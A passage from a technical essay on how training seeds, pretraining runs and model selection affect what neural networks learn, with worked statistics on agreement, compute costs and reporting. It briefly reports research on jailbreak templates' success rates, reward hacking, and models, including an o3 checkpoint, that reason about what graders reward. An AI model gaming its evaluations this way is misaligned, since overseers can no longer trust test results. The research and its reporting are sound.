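"Diversify and Disambiguate" tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which, during training, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, and an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, as one would expect if both members had learned the background. In another task, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle, and during training either one was enough to predict the label. DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy on new combinations, while the methods that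 learn a single rule did no better than guessing. DivDis needed only one label to choose the right head.

The advantage depends on how severe the ambiguity is. On photographs of faces where the misleading cue matched the label in most but not all cases, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group and an existing method scored 81.1%, with both tuned for that measure.

### What forced diversity depends on

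*Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes a similar method, D-BAT, which trains one model normally and then trains a second to contradict it on unlabelled data. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the first of two labels, the extra loss on each unlabelled example is

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

which is small when the two models confidently disagree.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared D-BAT and DivDis while varying how often the misleading cue gave the right answer in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the cue was always wrong, because a model that always contradicts it is then right. DivDis worked best when the cue was right half the time, because the true rule is then independent of the cue. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the data departed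 from its best case. When the cue was always right, both methods performed at chance, because the unlabelled data had no examples on which the cue and the true rule differed.

The choice of architecture and pretraining also mattered. Going from the best combination to the second best could lower the score by up to 20 points, and no combination was best on both of the real-world datasets. In one experiment, the researchers kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled data. A simple network scored 89.2% with one unlabelled set and 55.4% with the other, while a convolutional network scored 56.7% and 77.0%.

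Searching for more hypotheses did not help. On the bird photographs, D-BAT scored 57.1% with the second-best network whether it looked for two hypotheses or five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For a two-label task with N unfamiliar examples, there can be 2N − 1 hypotheses that all fit the training data and agree with one another on at most half of the examples, yet none of them does better than guessing. To work, the methods need the network's bias towards sensible rules as well as the pressure to differ.

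All of these scores also assume that someone picks the best hypothesis afterwards without error.

Unlike disagreement between ordinary runs, forced disagreement shows only that the training data allow a second rule, not that normal training would ever produce it. This is because a flexible network can fit the training data and behave in almost any way on other inputs. The detection-rate formula therefore no longer applies, but forced disagreement still gives a developer a list of candidate goals for a stress test, including some that no ordinary run would have revealed. Zhang and colleagues' search for a better-aligned version of a misaligned model used ordinary runs, which varied in learning schedule but were not forced to differ in behavior.

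### Two hypotheses about the coin

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with a method called ACE. They first trained an agent on standard levels. The agent then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, mostly by moving right, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from the first 50 timesteps. ACE used these images, along with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, to produce two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin.

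A person then looked at one typical high-scoring image for each of the two candidate reward functions and chose one function, which provided a single bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 timesteps on levels with displaced coins, using the chosen function as its reward. The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two functions, without using the human choice.

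| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Blind rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

With 50,000 test levels per agent, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, so the differences between these agents are real. The agent trained with the human choice also turned back for a coin it had passed, which the standard agent did not do. But the paper gives one score per agent, with no spread between runs, and the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how reliably it finds the right two candidates. The ACE agents also had extra training on levels of the test type, which may have improved their general skill even though they received no true reward there.

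Maximizing the average is a reasonable way to be cautious when an agent can make progress on both goals. When the goals conflict, it compromises between the right goal and a wrong one, and the agent would do better to stop and ask.

The human choice was easy in CoinRun because one image showed a coin and the other showed a wall. It would be much harder to choose between a language model's possible goals of serving its users and pleasing its grader. Those goals call for different behavior where the grader is wrong, and people may be wrong about the same cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a related assumption, that their method needs a reliable reward for the true goal on the levels that separate it from the wrong one. They note that real reward functions may be faulty on those levels.

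### Does agreement predict accuracy?

Researchers have also used agreement to estimate how well models do on unlabelled data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when a group of networks moves from familiar to unfamiliar data, the accuracies of single models and the agreement rates of pairs often follow the same line. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, then

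Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b,

and the same a and b hold with "agreement" in place of "accuracy". Agreement needs no labels, so a researcher can estimate a and b from it and then predict accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84.1% of familiar examples and 69.1% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 93.3% and 81.6%. Converted to standard deviations of a normal distribution, these rates are 1.0 and 0.5 for the first pair and 1.5 and 0.9 for the second. The line through these two points has slope a = 0.8 and intercept b = −0.3. If accuracy follows the same line, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar examples, or 1.28 standard deviations, should score 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.724 on new ones, which is about 77%.

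Whether this works depends on what makes the models differ. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) lightly fine-tuned pretrained models and varied one source of randomness at a time. The table shows the average error of the predicted scores, as a percentage of the true score.

| What varied between runs | Damaged photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
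|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Fine-tuning runs that differed only in their data order or data subset agreed too much on unfamiliar inputs, so the method tended to predict too small a drop in accuracy. Anyone who fine-tunes a pretrained model several times to look for disagreement should therefore at least give any new layers different initial weights in each run. The source of randomness mattered much less in networks trained from scratch for many passes through the data. Language models from different developers, fine-tuned for the same task, also followed the line well.

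Later studies mostly support agreement as a way to rank models. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.926 on artistic renderings of familiar objects and 0.979 on microscope images of cells, even though the models' confidence was badly calibrated on both. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found that agreement had a correlation of 0.88 with true performance on unfamiliar blood-cell images, while accuracy on familiar images had a correlation of only 0.27. A measure that needs only one model's predictions did as well as agreement, at 0.89. The study did not test the agreement measures with a changed mix of cell types.

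If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, so you can check when the method is likely to fail. This happened with tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, and Saxena and colleagues left such cases out of their main comparison. The original paper does not present the pattern as universal, and *ALSA* (2025) cites a proof that no method of estimating accuracy can be reliable under every possible shift.

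Comparing models can miss a wrong rule that they all follow. Pairs will then agree as often on new data as on familiar data, their agreement rates will fall on a line, and the line will predict no loss of accuracy. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned come close to this on passive sentences. None scored above 4%, and since there were only two possible answers, any two of the models must have agreed on at least 92% of the sentences.

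## What to do when only one run is affordable, and how to choose among several

Repeating a training run to compare seeds is expensive. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their initial weights. Each run used 256 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours, so the ten runs used about 153,000 GPU-hours. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained one model at each of eight sizes and decided against repeating the runs because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million.

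Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours in total. If the $10 million covers 25 runs at every size, that is about $2.94 per GPU-hour, which gives a rough cost for a sweep at any one size.

| Parameters | GPU-hours for one run | Cost of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | $0.04 million |
| 410 million | 2,540 | $0.19 million |
| 1 billion | 4,830 | $0.35 million |
| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | $2.5 million |
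| 12 billion | 72,300 | $5.3 million |

All these models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens. A model with 120 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would take 100 times as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter model. At the same price per unit of compute, one run would cost about $21 million and ten would cost $210 million.

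This relation also shows how much smaller than the main model the models in a sweep must be. If a developer can use as much compute for a sweep of n runs as for the main model, each run gets 1/n of that compute. If parameters and tokens shrink in proportion, each model has 1/√n of the parameters. With ten runs, the models are about a third the size of the main one. With the 300 clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate above 1%, they are about a seventeenth the size. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for lack of compute. At Pythia's rates of compute use, their 45 new runs would have taken less compute than a single run of the 12-billion-parameter model.

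Above that size, developers have to use substitutes.

| Substitute | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat only post-training | Other pretraining runs would have given much the same starting point | Differences that come from the pretraining run |
| Branch late from one pretraining run | The behaviour is still open at the branch point | Whatever the shared part of the run has already settled |
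| Sweep small models and extrapolate | The spread between runs changes little, or predictably, with size | Behaviours and failures that only larger models have |
| Inspect checkpoints of one run | Changes over time resemble differences between runs, or the final behaviour shows early | Goals that this run never had, and behaviours that appear late |

### Repeating only post-training

Refusal rates correlate at 0.984 between post-trained copies of one pretraining run but at only 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs, so varying only the post-training seed can make a result look much more settled than it is. Chang and colleagues also ranked 91 attack templates, standard wordings that wrap a harmful request, by how often they got past a model's safeguards. The best template was the same in 67% of pairs of models that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that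 differed in pretraining run. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, changing the post-training seed reversed their order 2.2% of the time, while changing the pretraining run reversed it 25.3% of the time.

Averaging over post-training seeds doesn't remove the variation between pretraining runs either. Six post-training seeds on one pretrained model would estimate a recipe's overall refusal rate with a standard error of √(2.7² + 2.1²/6) ≈ 2.8 points, where 2.7 is the standard deviation between pretraining runs and 2.1 is the standard deviation between post-training seeds. More seeds could not reduce the error below 2.7 points, but three pretraining runs, each post-trained once, would reduce it to 2.0.

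A post-training sweep is still the right experiment for a developer who will build everything on one pretrained model and only wants to know how much post-training can change.

### Branching late from one run

If path dependence is high, much of the final behaviour may be fixed before a late branch begins, but branches can still differ in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* branched a 1-billion-parameter model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained each branch on a different final 500 million tokens. One branch got web text, and another got safety text containing harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All branches then had identical post-training, with three seeds each.

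After supervised fine-tuning, these two branches scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. The next stage trained them on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned it equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch.

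The difference shrank when the researchers branched later and kept the final stretch at 500 million tokens. The safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points when branching at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it may be zero. Shortening the final stretch at the early branch point also weakened the effect. Late branches may give similar results only because they had little time to diverge, in which case their similarity is almost no evidence about separate runs. These branches also differed in their text, not their seed, and reshuffling the same text would probably have a smaller effect.

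Late branching works better for testing what a particular change in the data would do. Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and otherwise repeated the data exactly. In their 6.9-billion-parameter model, this turned a bias towards gender stereotypes into a bias against them on one benchmark. Retraining only the last 7% would have taken about 2,300 GPU-hours, compared with 33,500 for the full run.

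### Extrapolating from small models

Some results carry over between model sizes. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between shared and separate pretraining runs at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. The SimHack simulator, fitted to a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted when reward hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter one. All of these models are far smaller than the largest ones.

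Other results would have misled someone who trained only small models. In van der Wal and colleagues' sweep of 50 runs, two had loss spikes, and both were among the ten runs at the largest size. If spikes were equally likely at every size, the chance of this would be about 4%. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy came to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after about 45% of training. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, there was no group of successful runs below a certain size.

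Small models may also lack the competence a test requires. Madaan and colleagues' ten models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, which has four options per question, so the 0.5-point spread was between models that were close to guessing. A 13-billion-parameter model in the same study improved suddenly after about 800 billion tokens, nearly four times as much text as the ten had seen. When the ten models scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, their accuracy rose to 37.5% and the spread fell to 0.1 points. A small-model sweep for objectives should therefore start with the competence check.

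Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used models trained on 25 pretraining datasets to test when small models predict the ranking of larger ones. For each benchmark, they divided the widest gap between models' scores by the typical fluctuation between one model's last few checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained 63% of the variance in how often the small models put two datasets in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did. Replacing accuracy with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer improved the predictions on 90% of benchmarks. A stress test for objectives could similarly record the probability of each action as well as the action taken. But Heineman and colleagues predicted which dataset does better, and a recipe's average can carry over to a larger size even if its run-to-run spread does not.

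### Inspecting the checkpoints of one run

Testing checkpoints takes little compute. Madaan and colleagues needed about 28 GPU-hours to run 13 benchmarks on one checkpoint, so testing all 21 checkpoints of a training run added less than 4% to the run's compute.

Heineman and colleagues suggest using a run's last checkpoints to estimate how noisy a benchmark is. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs, with R² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. This is useful for deciding which benchmarks to trust, but the correlation doesn't mean that the two spreads are equal in size. The method may also fail badly for goals. If half of all runs always choose the key and half always choose the chest, every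 run will still look steady from one late checkpoint to the next.

Early checkpoints are also a poor guide to a model's final answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers during training with its own final answers. At step 10,000 of 143,000, agreement (Cohen's κ) was about 0.5, roughly the same as between two finished models with different seeds. Agreement then rose until the end of training.

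A developer who can do only one large run should probably first run a sweep at the largest size that allows several full runs and produces competent models, then repeat post-training on the large model, and stress-test checkpoints from both. The compute for one run at 12 billion parameters would be enough for about 15 runs at 1 billion.

### Choosing among finished runs

A developer with several runs usually wants to release only one. When the training recipe is underspecified, held-out scores don't help with the choice because the candidates score alike. Choosing by a stress test can help, but only with what that test covers. For example, Jordan's image networks that did well on sketches had no detectable advantage on familiar objects in unusual settings. The chosen run's score will also overestimate its true performance, because the best of many runs usually scores highest partly by luck.

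Suppose a developer trains 20 maze agents and wants the one that most reliably picks the chest. Their true rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer tests each agent on a separate set of 100 mazes, measurement noise adds a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 4.9 points, so the observed rates have a standard deviation of √(4² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.3 points. The highest of 20 values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 60 + 1.87 × 6.3 ≈ 72%. But only 4²/6.3² ≈ 40% of the observed variance comes from true differences between agents, so the winner's expected true rate is above the mean by only about 40% of its 12-point lead, which makes it about 65%.

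| Mazes per agent | Winner's score | Winner's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 67% |

If all the agents had been identical, the top score over 100 mazes would still have been about 69%. With the larger test, the selected agent is better and its score is less inflated.

The remedy is a second test that wasn't used to make the choice. On 1,000 new mazes, the agent chosen with the smaller test would score about 65%, give or take 1.5 points, and this is the figure to publish. Chang and colleagues similarly used half of a model's answers to pick out the prompts it answered most often, then measured the rate on the other half.

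If a developer dislikes the second result and switches to the runner-up, the second test has become part of the selection, and the developer needs a third. Testing on new mazes of the same kind corrects only for luck. To find out whether the chosen agent pursues the chest more generally, the developer needs a second test that differs from the first, for example one with objects in other colours.

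### Models that merely pass the test

Choosing among runs by a test selects for whatever helps a model pass it. The safety branch in *Similar Models Learn Differently* ended post-training with a higher refusal rate on harmful requests, so a developer choosing by that rate would have picked it. But it also refused more harmless requests, and an automated classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' outputs were.

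The problem is worse if some models have learned to do whatever an evaluation seems to reward. In an invented example, 80% of runs learn a wrong goal that the test exposes, 15% learn the intended goal, and 5% learn to do whatever seems to be rewarded. If all the runs in the first group fail and all the others pass, discarding the failures raises the last group's share from 5% to 25%. A longer test of the same kind wouldn't lower that share. Højmark and colleagues found that a late checkpoint of o3 reasoned about what its graders would reward. Their method of changing a model's beliefs about the grader might distinguish such models from those that learned the intended goal.

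Retraining until a run passes has the same effect as discarding failures. Adjusting the recipe after each failure also fits the recipe to the test. When most runs fail, it makes more sense to add training data that separates the goals than to search for a lucky seed, and then to check the result with a test that wasn't used during development. Any chosen model needs retesting after further training, since two models that pass equally well can respond differently to that training.

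### How to word and report a finding

The wording of a claim should match what the researcher repeated.

| Evidence | A claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One finished model | This model picked the key in 73 of 100 mazes. |
| Five post-training seeds on one pretrained model | Five models post-trained from this checkpoint picked the key in 70–76% of mazes. |
| Ten full runs | Nine of ten runs of this recipe preferred the key (95% interval for the true share: 55% to 99.7%). |
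| One unusual run, confirmed on new mazes | This recipe can produce an agent that prefers the key. |

A single model is enough for the last claim, but it can't support "this recipe produces agents that prefer the key" or "this dataset teaches agents to prefer keys".

If the budget allows only one extra run, repeating the baseline with a new seed is usually more useful than trying another recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call this repeat the control condition for every comparison, because it shows how much results differ when only the seed changes. Two runs give only a crude estimate of that variation, since the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.45 to 32 times the observed one. A large gap between the two runs is still a clear sign that results vary with the seed, but a small gap is only weak evidence that they don't.

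At a minimum, a report should give:

- the number of complete training runs, counted separately from checkpoints and test questions
- what varied between them, such as initial weights, data order, the pretraining run or the post-training seed, and what stayed fixed
- every run's result, not just the mean or the best
- any failed or excluded runs, with the rule for excluding them
- how the researcher chose any model singled out for discussion, and which tests influenced the choice

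A report that says "We used 20 seeds" should also say what the seeds controlled. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the 20 seeds controlled only how finished models sampled their answers, and scores still varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, with the most variation on tests with 30 or 40 questions. Readers can't infer from that variation what a second training run would have produced. When the models share a pretrained checkpoint, the report should name the checkpoint and describe the last text it was trained on, as *Similar Models Learn Differently* recommends.

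Failed runs are easy to miss. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its score was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its model size, and this identified the two runs with loss spikes. With few runs, however, bad scores can inflate the standard deviation so much that the rule misses them. If two runs out of ten failed equally badly and the other eight scored the same, each failure would be only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule would miss both, although a plot of all ten scores would make them obvious.
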